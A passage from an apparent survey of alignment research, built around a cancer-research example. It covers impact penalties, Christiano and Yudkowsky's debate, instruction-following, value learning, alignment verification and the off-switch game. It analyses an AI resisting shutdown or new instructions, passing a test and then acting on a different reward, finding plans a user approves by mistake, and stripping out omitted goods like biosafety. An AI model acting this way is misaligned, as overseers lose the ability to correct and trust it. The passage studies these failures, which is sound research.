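| Hospitals lose income from cancer care | Penalty | No penalty | Acceptable |
| The cure copies itself and destroys the biosphere | Penalty | No penalty | Never |
| The AI kills people to keep total deaths steady | Lower penalty | Penalty | Never |
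| The laboratory spends money on materials | Penalty | Penalty | Acceptable |

Neither rule matches the last column. People sort these effects easily, but they do it by asking whether each one is acceptable, which is a question about values. If the AI has to ask that too, telling it to have a low impact no longer has an advantage over telling it to avoid bad impacts.

Researchers have proposed several ways to separate intended effects from side effects without asking what people value. Taylor and colleagues suggest using cause and effect, since results of the finished cure are usually intended and other changes usually aren't. They acknowledge that this test can fail in both directions. A badly built house may collapse on its owner, which is a result of the finished house but not an intended one. Buying the bricks is harmless, even though it isn't a result of the finished house.

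Arbital considers having the AI aim for the consequences that most successful cures would have. Most ways of curing cancer lead to patients noticing that they are well, and very few destroy the biosphere. But typical consequences can be bad. Arbital gives the example of an AI told to shut down a nuclear plant, which should try to release less radiation than usual. Similarly, most cancer drugs are toxic, so an AI that aimed for typical consequences would have no reason to look for a gentle one.

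Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate a cleverer version with stock tips. In a medical adaptation, a laboratory has a thousand candidate molecules and will test one of them. If the AI is on, it names the molecule, and if it is off, the laboratory picks at random. Later the laboratory announces whether the molecule worked. The AI has to keep the world in which its choice works similar to the world in which a random choice happened to work. Deaths fall in both worlds, so the AI gains nothing by raising them again. A molecule with some monstrous extra effect would stand out from the ordinary successes of random choice.

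This seems to remove the constant-death-rate problem without any theory of value. It works because people could have had the same success by luck, and Armstrong and Levinstein say the chance of this must not be too small. The method therefore suits choosing from a list that people have already drawn up, but not running a whole research programme, where the successes people most hope for are ones they would never have found by luck.

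Arbital's fallback is to have people make a few of the value judgments for the AI. They tell it which large effects of a cure are allowed, such as patients feeling healthier and more people staying alive and using resources, and the AI keeps all its other effects small. It also reports every large effect it expects, biggest first, so that nothing big happens without its operators knowing. The AI then has to know which effects are large, but not which are good.

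A cure would also put oncologists out of work and make pension funds pay out for longer. Listing such effects one by one would take too long, but a single sentence could allow whatever follows from people living longer because their cancer is gone. That covers the pension funds but not the copying machines, whose spread doesn't depend on anyone living longer. It doesn't cover everything (a cure could also make people less afraid of smoking), but the AI can ask about the rest. However, an AI penalised for unlisted effects would benefit from getting its operators to list more of them. According to Arbital, designers would have to prevent the AI from wanting this, or from seeking out effects that the operators would approve by mistake.

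### Predicting people or asking them

Paul Christiano thought that Yudkowsky was going to great trouble to avoid something easy, and the two argued about it at length in the comments on the Arbital article. Christiano favoured what he called act-based agents, which do what their users would want done in the short term. To compare the two approaches, he proposed taking any genie that is safe when it consults people and turning it into a "pseudo-genie". Whenever the original would consult someone, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the answer and acts as if it had received it.

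He saw a large practical gain. A genie needs a person for every decision of any length. Those people may need advice from other AI systems, which also need people. In the cancer programme, an ethics board that had to answer every question itself would soon be the slowest part of the research.

Christiano also doubted that the genie could do without predictions. To follow an order to do no harm, an AI has to predict what its user would call harm, and he saw little hope of defining harm directly. Yudkowsky disagreed, and said this was probably the core of their dispute. He thought it plausibly much easier to have a cautious genie make a burrito than to have an AI predict everything people would think about the long-term effect of AI burrito-making on society. In his view, the genie only has to avoid needless changes and report the large ones. It will avoid some harmless things and ask some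 unnecessary questions, but these mistakes do little damage. He put the probability that a sovereign would be much harder to build than a genie at over 50%.

Christiano thought that errors in predicting people are mostly harmless. An AI that misjudges its user will do things the user doesn't quite want, which is regrettable in the way a failed experiment is. The catastrophes he worried about come from an AI competently pursuing an alien goal, and a mistaken guess about somebody's wishes needn't produce one. In Arbital's *Act based agents* he wrote that you need "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. He also thought designers could train a classifier to flag instructions with even a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection from the user, and that it would catch most of the instructions users really would object to.

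This is a strong argument about crude cases such as kidnapping. It is weaker, as Christiano acknowledged, for an AI that searches for plans the model will accept. He said plans should never be optimised to get past the classifier, but Yudkowsky expected something like this to happen anyway. An AI that seeks approval may search through many proposals and find one that its user would approve by mistake and that would kill the user. Better predictions wouldn't help, because the AI would have correctly predicted the user's approval.

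Yudkowsky (2015) raised two further objections in a reply on 31 December. He first imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red", and the person is appalled. The AI's guess was reasonable given the earlier answers, but any human could see it was wrong. Yudkowsky argued that the questions where people's values matter most may be like the tenth barrel, because earlier answers don't settle them, and that a real person should be present for those questions.

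His other objection is that an AI that always acts on its best guess about what a person would say will miss remarks that are rare but important. Suppose a person would make such a remark in about one of every hundred rounds of instructions. An AI that always guesses they won't make it will be right 99% of the time. But over a hundred rounds, a real person would have about a 63% chance of making it at least once, if the rounds are independent, while the AI's imaginary person never would. For example, a member of the ethics board might ask, at one meeting in a hundred, whether the programme has built enough laboratories. A simulated board that always gave its most likely response would never ask this, so it would approve laboratories indefinitely.

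Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would notice that the remark was overdue. An AI could also choose its predictions at random, in proportion to their probability, instead of always choosing the most likely one. Both fixes need a better model of people than the vague one Christiano thought was enough to prevent murder. They also don't help much if the rare remark depends on the person having lived through the previous ninety-nine meetings, because nobody lived through them.

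By the end, Yudkowsky and Christiano had moved closer together. Yudkowsky mostly accepted that a safe genie plus good enough predictions would give a safe pseudo-genie, provided the predictions were actually accurate and not just reasonable given the data. He didn't expect the AIs worth building first to predict people that well at the critical moments. Christiano wrote on Arbital that Yudkowsky still objected to his optimism about robustness. Yudkowsky suspected a difference in temperament, since he, unlike Christiano, thought of alignment as like building a space shuttle, where a single faulty seal destroys everything.

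The exchange predates large language models, and Yudkowsky's assumption that early AGIs would be very good at engineering but poor at predicting people is now outdated. He even considered a "behaviorist genie", which might invent advanced nanotechnology while its designers stopped it from modelling human minds in any detail. Such a system couldn't manipulate people very well, but it also couldn't guess what they would mind, so avoiding harm would depend entirely on keeping its impact low. Today's general-purpose models learned about people and chemistry from the same text, which makes Christiano's kind of AI the more natural one to build.

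### Armstrong's case for values

By 2021, Stuart Armstrong, who helped invent the low-impact approach, had argued that it couldn't work for a powerful AI that didn't already have a good grasp of human values. He focused on Yudkowsky's test task, in which an AI has to place two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate without wrecking the world. Many people hoped to build an AI that could do this safely and add human values later.

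Armstrong's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A powerful AI that isn't shut in a box will affect the world, if only because people know it exists and it orders supplies.
2. People want it to have no large or dangerous effects.
3. Which effects are large or dangerous depends on what people value.
4. So the AI has to understand human values well, including in situations unlike any that people have been in.

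The argument depends mostly on the third step, which he supports with an example. Suppose the AI realises that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison, so an AI that measured its effects in purely physical terms might kill everyone as part of correcting the orbits. People don't care about the orbits, and they don't much care that the AI's activity will change which couples meet and so which children are born. They care intensely about much smaller physical changes, such as who owns what. Even after finishing the job, the AI has to decide who may use its leftover machines.

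This problem affects the fallback of reporting large effects first. An AI that ranked its effects by mass might describe changes to the atmosphere for several pages before mentioning a plan to conscript test subjects.

Rohin Shah accepted that what counts as "large" or "dangerous" depends on values, so any realistic safe AI will contain some information about them. He thought this a very weak conclusion, since even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contained a lot of that information, possibly more than he did. He did not think it meant designers must build in all of human values. An AI could do what a well-meaning human assistant would do when working for someone else. That takes some knowledge of people but no settled views on exotic philosophical cases.

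Armstrong answered that to make even a cup of tea safely, an AI would have to know so much about which trade-offs people accept that it would have little left to learn. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought this treated two separate difficulties as one. By watching a lot of videos, an AI could form a decent concept of what people widely regard as normal and uncontroversial. The designers would then have to motivate it to stay within those norms. That second task doesn't get harder as the norms get more complicated, because the AI learns the complications itself. Learning one person's exact preferences, with all their oddities, would take much more.

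Byrnes seems to have the better argument. Armstrong counts what the AI has to know, while Byrnes counts what people have to supply. For the cancer programme, the AI could have to know a great deal even if people have to supply only a little, much as a new hospital administrator knows thousands of things about acceptable behaviour that aren't in the contract.

Armstrong then asked what an AI should do if it knows that its work will bring one of two new AI designs into use, and that either would put the world in a situation nobody has experienced. Ordinary norms give little guidance about which to prefer. Shah said that the AI should, like a good personal assistant, explain both possibilities truthfully and ask. If it can foresee that the answer will depend on the order of its questions, it should ask how the person would like to be asked. If that fails too, it can choose at random or take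 some average. Byrnes would have the AI treat anything that "takes the world into uncharted territory" as unacceptable without permission.

Wei Dai, who writes on philosophical problems in alignment, replied with a less comforting case, in which somebody threatens to create enormous numbers of suffering simulated minds unless they get their way. A person who doesn't know how much such minds matter is easier to threaten. Shah agreed that full knowledge of values would help in this case, while an assistant's good intentions alone might not. But the case is far removed from cancer research, and he thought most failures that come purely from not knowing values would be unlikely, unimportant, or avoidable by asking.

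Settling this dispute would not remove the main danger as Yudkowsky came to see it. In *AGI Ruin*, his later list of reasons for pessimism, he says that by calling alignment lethally difficult he means that it is hard to get a powerful AI to do a job without killing everyone, not that it is hard to match exact human values or settle moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. An AI that killed everyone might know perfectly well that people object to dying. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise argues, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, that much of the safety will have to come from AIs that refuse to go rogue, and less from AIs that share people's long-term goals. He thinks the refusal needn't rest on human-like motives, as long as it holds in every dangerous situation the AI actually meets.

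### Following instructions

If an AI can fill most gaps in its knowledge by asking, designers could build it around asking. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in neuroscience, made this case in 2024. He expected developers to build the first AGIs to follow instructions, whatever alignment researchers preferred, because developers would want to stay in control. Customers would want instruction-following AGIs too, since they pay for help with their own projects.

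Herd called his version "do what I mean and check" and modeled it on a good employee. When asked to raise sales of one product, a good employee doesn't take customers from the company's other product. When asked to set up a European division, they bring back several plans before committing any money, because each plan closes off different options. Even if they are quite sure the boss needs a holiday, they ask before clearing the boss's diary. An AI like this has to learn what people usually mean by their words, but it doesn't have to learn what would be good for them, or solve ethics, before somebody switches it on.

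He thought the approach would tolerate mistakes. As long as the AI more or less wants to follow instructions and more or less understands "tell the truth", its users can question it about its goals, correct the problems they find, and keep doing so as it gets more capable. This relies on the AI improving over months or years. If it went from ordinary to overwhelming ability in a day, its users wouldn't have time to question and correct it.

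A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) was less confident that instruction-following would be easy and more confident that developers would try it. The first of four difficulties he describes is that an AI whose strongest goal is to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to resist new ones, since a change of orders would prevent it from finishing. If told to complete a trial, it might block the message that cancels the trial. Herd suggests ranking the next instruction above the current one, but then the AI has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't receive instructions afterwards. So he puts shutting down on request first, staying open to new instructions second and the current task third. He calls this uncomfortably like "a clumsy hack" but thinks it might work, since even current language models handle ranked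 goals fairly well.

The second difficulty Herd raises is whom the AI should obey. It has to recognise its principal (the person entitled to instruct it), handle a committee that disagrees, and know what to do if the principal dies. It also has to withstand jailbreaks, which are messages written to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. An AI trained above all to follow instructions may follow instructions from a stranger. Herd suggests using a second system to watch for such messages and giving fewer people access, but he doesn't expect either measure to be perfect.

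The remaining two problems go beyond any single programme. First, if many people control obedient AGIs, some will give foolish or malicious orders, and Herd sees no realistic protection except for governments to limit how many people have one. Second, developers train models to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems as well as to obey, and an AI that remembers its own reasoning may settle conflicts between these aims in ways nobody predicted. For example, an AI that will cure cancer on request and refuse to harm anyone will eventually have to decide what to do about a toxic drug in an early trial.

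Commenters on the 2025 list objected that the word "mean" brings back the problem that instruction-following was supposed to avoid. To know what somebody means, an AI has to know what they want, and an AI that did this perfectly would in effect share their values. There also isn't always one right interpretation of what somebody wants. Somebody who keeps trying to give up smoking may really want to stop, or may want to smoke and feel obliged to say otherwise. An AI asked to fetch coffee could fetch it, or rearrange the person's life so that they sleep better and no longer need any.

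Herd conceded that following instructions perfectly would require a perfect understanding of values. He argued that following instructions imperfectly is still much safer than trying imperfectly to act on someone's values directly, because the principal can explain further and the AI can ask. That seems right for the coffee, where the AI can ask which reading the user has in mind and a wrong guess wastes only one cup. But in a five-year trial, the AI would need to recognise the ambiguity before the first patient enrolled, so it would need to know which misunderstandings would be serious.

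Another objection is harder for Herd to answer because it isn't about understanding the principal. One commenter pointed out that the more an AI can do, the more ways there are for an innocent-looking request to hurt somebody else. Neither a list of forbidden actions nor a ranking of whose orders come first will cover them all. The commenter concluded that the AI must weigh the consequences for other people, which it can't do without understanding and applying human values. Herd agreed that developers might combine obedience with human values, but expected them to give obedience priority, since an AI that puts its own moral judgment first is harder to correct. In the cancer programme, the instructions come from the funder and not from the people who live next to the laboratory, so the AI will ask about those people's safety only if the funder or the law has told it to, or if it already knows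 that they would mind being put at risk.

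## Formal results on how much data is enough

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of Russell's claim that a system pushes anything missing from its objective to extremes. The result applies to goods, like the neighbours' safety, that take resources the AI could use for something else.

### Leaving out one good

In their model, people always prefer more of each of several goods, but the goods compete for limited resources. Each good has a minimum level, and the AI's objective includes only some of the goods. If the AI eventually settles on a final state, every good that the objective omits ends up at its minimum. The proof is short. If an omitted good were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a good in its objective, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

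Suppose the cancer programme has 12 units of resources to divide among cures ($c$), patient safety ($s$) and biosafety ($b$), which here means keeping the laboratories from harming anyone outside them. The true value of a split is

$$\sqrt{c} + \sqrt{s} + \sqrt{b}, \qquad c + s + b = 12 .$$

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The programme starts at (2, 2, 8). Its managers take biosafety for granted and score the AI only on $\sqrt{c} + \sqrt{s}$.

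| Cures, patient safety, biosafety | AI's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 (the start) | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 (the best split) | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5.56, 5.56, 0.89 | 4.71 | 5.66 |
| 6, 6, 0 (where the AI stops) | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The AI moves resources out of biosafety until biosafety has none left. Its score rises from 2.83 to 4.90, while true value rises at first, because the programme was overspending on biosafety, and then falls from its starting level of 5.66 to 4.90. If the AI raises the other two goods equally, true value stays above its starting level until biosafety has dropped from 8 to about 0.9. Managers who reviewed the objective early would have concluded that it was working well.

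The loss in this example is limited because having no biosafety counts as zero, not as a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted good must be able to fall low enough. If the example used logarithms instead of square roots, true value would fall without limit as biosafety ran out, which is probably a better description of a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses.

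Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose three remedies. One is to hold every omitted good at its current level, an idealised version of the impact penalties that researchers have tried in simulated worlds. Any rise in the AI's score is then a real gain. In the example, however, no gain is possible, because fixing biosafety at 8 leaves 4 units for the other two goods, and those units are already divided in the best way.

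Another remedy is to keep changing the objective so that it always includes the goods people would gain most from increasing now. At (2, 2, 8), a little more spending on cures or patient safety adds twice as much value as the same spending on biosafety, so the managers' objective is right for now. At (4, 4, 4), all three goods are worth the same at the margin, and the managers have to stop the AI before it starts doing harm. This works only if the AI doesn't change the world faster than people can react and doesn't waste resources. An AI that could wreck biosafety for a tiny gain in cures might do so before anyone could step in, so the only way to guarantee against a loss would be to switch it off immediately.

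Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. At each stage, the objective covers the good people most want more of and the good they can best spare, and everything else stays fixed. The AI might first even out cures and biosafety, which gives (5, 2, 5), then cures and patient safety, which gives (3.5, 3.5, 5), and so on towards (4, 4, 4). True value rises from 5.66 to 5.89, then to 5.98, and approaches 6.

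People then never have to write down the whole formula for true value, since each stage only requires comparing two goods near their present levels. But they must know that biosafety belongs on the list, and they must keep monitoring it.

Goods don't always compete. A better microscope might help to find cures without reducing biosafety. But a capable AI will make such improvements first, and once it has made them all, it can raise its score only by reducing another good.

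### Telling preferences from mistakes

With inverse reinforcement learning, the AI would infer what the managers care about from what they do, instead of from the list. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't reveal this, however much of it the AI sees.

One formal result models a person as a reward function $R$, which is what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes all her errors and biases. Together they produce her behaviour, $p(R) = \pi$. The result assumes the AI already knows what she would do in every situation, so a shortage of data isn't the problem. The AI still can't recover $R$, because for any reward function there is a planner that would have produced the same behaviour.

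An oncologist who gets consent from every volunteer may value consent and act sensibly. She may instead want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or she may want to experiment on people against their will but always choose the action that serves this wish worst. All three explanations predict everything she will ever do. Asking her doesn't help, because her answers are also behaviour, and someone who always acts against her own wishes would give misleading answers too.

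The formula Jeon and colleagues use to learn from choices has the same ambiguity. The probability of a choice depends only on the reward multiplied by $\beta$, the reliability with which the person picks well, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability the same. An AI that allowed $\beta$ to be negative couldn't tell a doctor who wants to protect patients and reliably does so from one who wants to harm them and reliably fails.

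Scientists often face this sort of problem, since many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and found that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. Any program that describes the oncologist's real wishes and way of thinking can also generate her behaviour. A few more lines turn that behaviour into an explanation in which she wants to do exactly what she does, whatever it is. Empty explanations like this one are therefore always among the shortest. The reversed explanation, in which she wants the opposite of what she really wants and always fails to get it, is about as short as the true one, because it only adds minus signs.

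The true explanation is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to include the size of each of her biases in each situation, and people's biases are irregular. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation.

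If an AI made no assumptions at all, then for any choice it made, there would be a reward function, consistent with all the evidence, under which that choice was at least half as bad as the worst one available.

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. An AI needs some too. The simplest is that people do better than chance at getting what they want, which makes $\beta$ positive and rules out the most frightening explanation, that the oncologist secretly wants to harm her patients.

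A patient who accepts a very toxic drug may value a small chance of living longer, or she may overestimate that chance. If the AI assumes that her errors are random when she is consistently too hopeful, it will become more and more confident that she doesn't mind toxicity. One could give the AI a list of known biases, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the list may omit important ones. Researchers have also tried having the AI learn the biases along with the preferences, starting from the assumption that people are nearly rational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann thought a version of this idea would be extremely difficult to put into practice.

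Alternatively, the AI could adopt the judgments that people make about one another. Most doctors would say that a patient who misunderstood the odds made a mistake, and that she would decide better if someone explained them. Relying on such judgments is itself a normative assumption, though few people would reject it. But the judgments vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values.

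### How many corrections an AI needs

Designers can calculate how many demonstrations an AI needs from a person if they assume that what she demonstrates is always the best choice by her own standards. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an AI that does one task after another for the same person. The AI knows the goal of each task but has to learn the person's background concerns, such as health, money, and moral and legal principles, which stay the same from task to task. An AI that knows it should cure cancer but has to learn what else matters is in much the same position.

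The AI needs very few demonstrations if it can design the tasks itself. In the proof, each situation gives the person a choice between staying in it and leaving for a neutral one, and the AI adds a reward or penalty for staying. If she stays despite a penalty of 0.5, the situation is worth at least 0.5 to her. Each round halves the range of possible values. If all values lie between −1 and 1, seven rounds are enough to find every value to within 0.01.

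The number of rounds doesn't increase with the number of situations. This depends on counting a person's choices in every situation as one demonstration, so with a thousand situations, seven demonstrations contain seven thousand choices. The tasks would also be strange. Nobody should run a trial to find out how large a bonus would make a doctor skip getting a patient's consent, so the AI could only ask about such cases as hypotheticals.

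In practice the AI has to take the tasks that come. Amin and colleagues have it propose a plan for each task, and the person corrects it only if the plan is worse than her own by more than some tolerance $\varepsilon$. The AI keeps track of a region containing every set of concerns she might have, and plans as if the set at the centre were right. Each correction rules out at least the half of the region on one side of the centre. The region can't shrink for ever, because it always keeps a small zone around the truth, so the number of mistakes is at most

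$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of separate concerns. With concerns weighted between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to about 100 mistakes for 3 concerns, 1,060 for 10 and 121,000 for 100.

These are upper limits, and a real AI might do far better. But Amin and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any method will make a number of mistakes at least roughly proportional to $d$. Their proof uses an adversary who always asks about the concern the AI is least sure of, at the point where its guess is no better than a coin toss.

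The bound limits the number of mistakes, not the number of tasks over which they occur or when they happen. An AI might run forty similar trials without a correction and then make its next mistake on the first trial in children, because nothing in the forty distinguished between adults and children. A long run without corrections therefore doesn't show that the AI has learned everything it needs.

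How much harm a mistake does depends on when somebody finds it. If an ethics board reads every proposal before the trial starts, a mistake causes only a delay, but the AI isn't being trusted in the sense that matters here. If the board reads only the results, some of the thousand mistakes may cause deaths. Amin and colleagues can promise an end to supervision only once the AI has identified the person's concerns, which it may never do if it can't choose its tasks.

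The results also assume that whoever set up the problem has already listed the $d$ possible concerns, so the AI learns only how much weight each one has. The same is true of some newer methods. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of named values, then use human behaviour to learn what each value means in practice and how much each person cares about it. They tested this on a simulated firefighting problem and on route choices in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. If the list for the cancer programme omits biosafety, giving the AI more corrections won't necessarily add it.

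### Testing an AI that has already learned

Checking an AI can take much less information than teaching one. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares the check to a driving test. The examiner only needs to find out whether the candidate would drive acceptably, not everything the candidate believes about driving.

Suppose the AI's only hard choices are whether to accept one more severe reaction in a trial in order to finish it a week, a month, six months or a year sooner. The doctors would accept the reaction for six months or a year, but not for a week or a month. Two questions are enough to test whether the AI would make the same choices: whether it would accept the reaction for a month, and whether it would for six months. If it refuses for a month, it will also refuse for a week, and if it accepts for six months, it will also accept for a year. An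 AI that thinks a severe reaction is worth two months and one that thinks it is worth five would both pass, and should, because they would make the same decisions. The test doesn't need an exact figure, although surveys can measure what patients would accept in such trades.

Brown and colleagues' general method works the same way. Every comparison between a best action and a worse one limits the weights the AI can have, and an AI whose weights satisfy all the limits will act as the human would want. Many of the limits are redundant, so the final test can be short. In a small grid world where the AI had to cross an island without falling in the water, two questions were enough to prove alignment. One checked that the AI would rather reach its destination than keep walking, and the other that it would rather walk further than touch the water.

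The number of questions depends on what the examiner can ask:

| What the examiner can see or ask | How many queries prove exact alignment |
|---|---|
| The AI's weights for each feature | One |
| The reward it gives to particular situations | At most one per feature |
| Which of two courses of events it prefers | Few, growing with the logarithm of the precision needed |
| What it does in particular situations | No number is enough |

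Watching what an AI does can't prove that it is exactly aligned, because an AI that sometimes chooses at random may happen to choose well during the test. Good behaviour is still evidence of alignment, and Brown and colleagues found that tests based on actions were often accurate.

Their most surprising result is that an examiner can check an AI across infinitely many environments with two queries, provided that the situations and the human's reward function stay the same. An AI that had to learn the reward function would need more queries as the number of situations grew. The examiner needs only two because she already knows the right answers and can build environments to fit them. As in the work of Amin and colleagues, each query is very large, since it reveals what the AI would do in every situation in one of these environments.

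Brown and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which the human can't write down a reward function and only compares pairs of simulated car journeys. When a computer gave the answers, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot test with real people's answers was 72% accurate, which is far too low for a cancer trial.

Two assumptions limit how far one can rely on such tests. The first is that the human and the AI describe the world by the same features. Otherwise, an AI could pass a test about toxicity and delay while caring nothing for biosafety. The second is that the AI's answers come from the reward function it will act on. An AI that recognised the test could give the right answers and then act on a different reward function.

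### When to ask

An AI that is still unsure what people want can ask them. Suppose a plan gains 10 if people would find it acceptable and loses 200 if they wouldn't, and asking costs 1 in delay and staff time. If the AI is 90% confident that the plan is acceptable, acting without asking is worth

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 200 = -11 .$$

If the AI asks, it goes ahead only with permission, so asking has an expected value of $0.9 \times 10 - 1 = 8$. Abandoning the plan has a value of 0. The AI clearly should ask, even though it is very probably right about what people want.

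More generally, let $p$ be the AI's confidence, $G$ the gain, $L$ the loss and $k$ the cost of asking. The AI should ask when

$$\frac{k}{G} < p < 1 - \frac{k}{L} .$$

With these numbers, the AI should drop the plan below 10% confidence, ask between 10% and 99.5%, and act without asking only above 99.5%. The upper limit is the same whether the plan would save ten lives or ten thousand, because if people would approve, the plan brings that benefit whether or not the AI asks first. A bigger benefit is a reason to skip asking only if asking would delay it.

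| Loss if people would object | Confidence needed to act without asking |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 99.5% |
| 2,000 | 99.95% |

So an AI that orders office supplies can manage with a crude idea of what people want, while an AI that changes trial protocols needs either a nearly perfect idea or the habit of asking. The second AI also needs a rough idea of how much people would mind an unacceptable plan, which can matter more than knowing whether they would mind. If it thought the loss from such a plan was 5 instead of 200, it would act at anything above 80% confidence, and would go ahead with the plan above.

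If an overworked ethics board raises the penalty for asking from 1 to 5, the AI should act without asking when it is more than 97.5% confident in a plan, and drop any plan it is less than 50% sure of. It would then take more risks and also give up on more good plans.

Researchers study this kind of decision with assistance games, in which a person and an AI both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. The AI learns about them from what the person does. In an early version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI can act, do nothing, or defer to a person who can switch it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reworks this game so that the person first sends the AI a set of choices as a message.

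"The Off-Switch Game" proves that deferring to a person is always best if she never errs, asking her has no downside, and the AI is unsure what she wants. If she sometimes errs and the AI is certain, it never defers, because it expects that letting her decide can only make the outcome worse. This holds even if its certainty is misplaced. For example, an AI that rounded its 90% confidence up to 100% might expect to gain 10 by acting and 9 by asking. It would then act, even if acting lost 11 on average because of the 10% risk it had ignored.

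The same thing happened in their simulations. In each of a thousand runs, the AI learned from 30 noisy choices and then decided whether to defer. When it kept only its single best estimate of the person's preferences, it never deferred. When it kept track of its uncertainty, even approximately, it sometimes did. An AI trained to produce one best guess may therefore know a good deal about people and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised.

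Asking the board about the original plan is still much better than acting alone, even if the board sometimes errs. Suppose it wrongly rejects one acceptable plan in ten and wrongly approves one unacceptable plan in ten. The value of asking then falls from 8 to 5.1, compared with −11 for acting alone. The confidence the AI needs to act alone falls from 99.5% to about 98.9%.

It also matters which plans the AI proposes to the board. Benavoli and colleagues compare an AI that proposes the plan that should bring the largest improvement with one that proposes the plan the person is most likely to accept. If the second AI knows her preferences and she never errs, it has no reason to prefer a large improvement to a tiny one. They call aiming for acceptance the corporate strategy, because it produces a lot of messages and many companies charge for AI by use.

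### Guessing what people would say

To judge the stakes of a new plan, an AI has to guess how people would feel about things they have never faced. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalisation problem. De Font-Reaulx would hate to have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had one there, so nobody could have learned this from watching him. He is still sure that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron whom he has never met would feel the same way.

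He argues that such guesses are possible because people value most things for the sake of other things. Somebody wants a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid the flu. An AI that knows the second and knows what vaccines do can infer the first, and it can also reason backwards from the vaccination to her dislike of flu. In his formula, the value of an outcome $o$ is whatever it is worth in itself plus its effects on other things people value. In the simplest case, its effect through another outcome $x$ is

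$$\big[V(x) - V(\text{not } x)\big]\,\big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \text{not } o)\big],$$

which is how much $x$ matters multiplied by how much $o$ changes its probability.

This could add the good that the managers left out. Suppose catching a dangerous infection is 1,000 points worse for a neighbour than staying well, and a new laboratory raises each neighbour's chance of infection by one in a thousand. The laboratory then lowers each neighbour's expected score by one point. The AI has inferred that people want biosafety from their desire to be healthy, which it could learn about from almost anyone. It will use this inference only if it treats its stated objective as incomplete, as Russell recommends.

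The usual methods lose this kind of information. If an AI watches someone get vaccinated and infers that she finds vaccination rewarding, it has learned nothing about flu. It has the same problem as an AI that learned to give the maximum tolerated dose without learning why.

De Font-Reaulx goes too far when he says that the complexity of human values is therefore no great obstacle. He doesn't estimate how many basic values an AI would have to learn before it could derive the rest, and some of the things that matter most in medicine may not be derivable. People value consent for more than its effect on health, and many would object to a secret experiment even if it helped its subjects. If consent matters in itself, the AI has to learn that separately. He also acknowledges that false beliefs are a problem. If someone wants to smoke only because she thinks it is harmless, the AI has to decide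 whether to go by what she wants or by what she would want if she knew the risks.

His examples are also easy, because nearly everyone agrees about scorpions and catastrophes. It is much harder to predict how many months of life a stranger would give up to avoid nerve damage. But to decide whether to ask, an AI needs only a rough idea of how much people would mind, and this kind of reasoning is good at providing one.

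De Font-Reaulx adds that the amount an AI has to know grows with what it can do. An AI that picks the next song has to predict reactions to very few kinds of event, and it can rely on statistics about other listeners, as Spotify does. An AI that might cause something unprecedented has no past reactions to rely on.

### When people can't choose

Asking people what they prefer works only if they can answer. Some options are hard to compare because each is better in a different way, and Benavoli and colleagues show what happens when people have to choose anyway. Companies often require a choice when they train language models, by asking people to pick the better of two answers without letting them say that neither is better.

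Suppose a patient compares two drugs. One is four points better for length of life and three points worse for comfort. On average she weights the two equally, but her weight on length of life varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1. If she has to choose, she will pick the longer life about 76% of the time. If one drug is better in both respects, she will always choose it.

She cares about two things and has no fixed rate of exchange between them, so none of her choices are mistakes. An AI that assumes she has a single scale of value will treat the other 24% as errors and conclude that she slightly prefers the longer life and isn't very good at choosing. If it also trusts its estimate completely, it will decide for her, because it expects her to get it wrong.

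Letting people say that they can't rank the options solves this problem. The AI can then learn two scales instead of one. Benavoli and colleagues proved that an AI with this kind of data no longer has a reason to bypass a person who makes no errors. It has more to learn, so it will probably ask more often.

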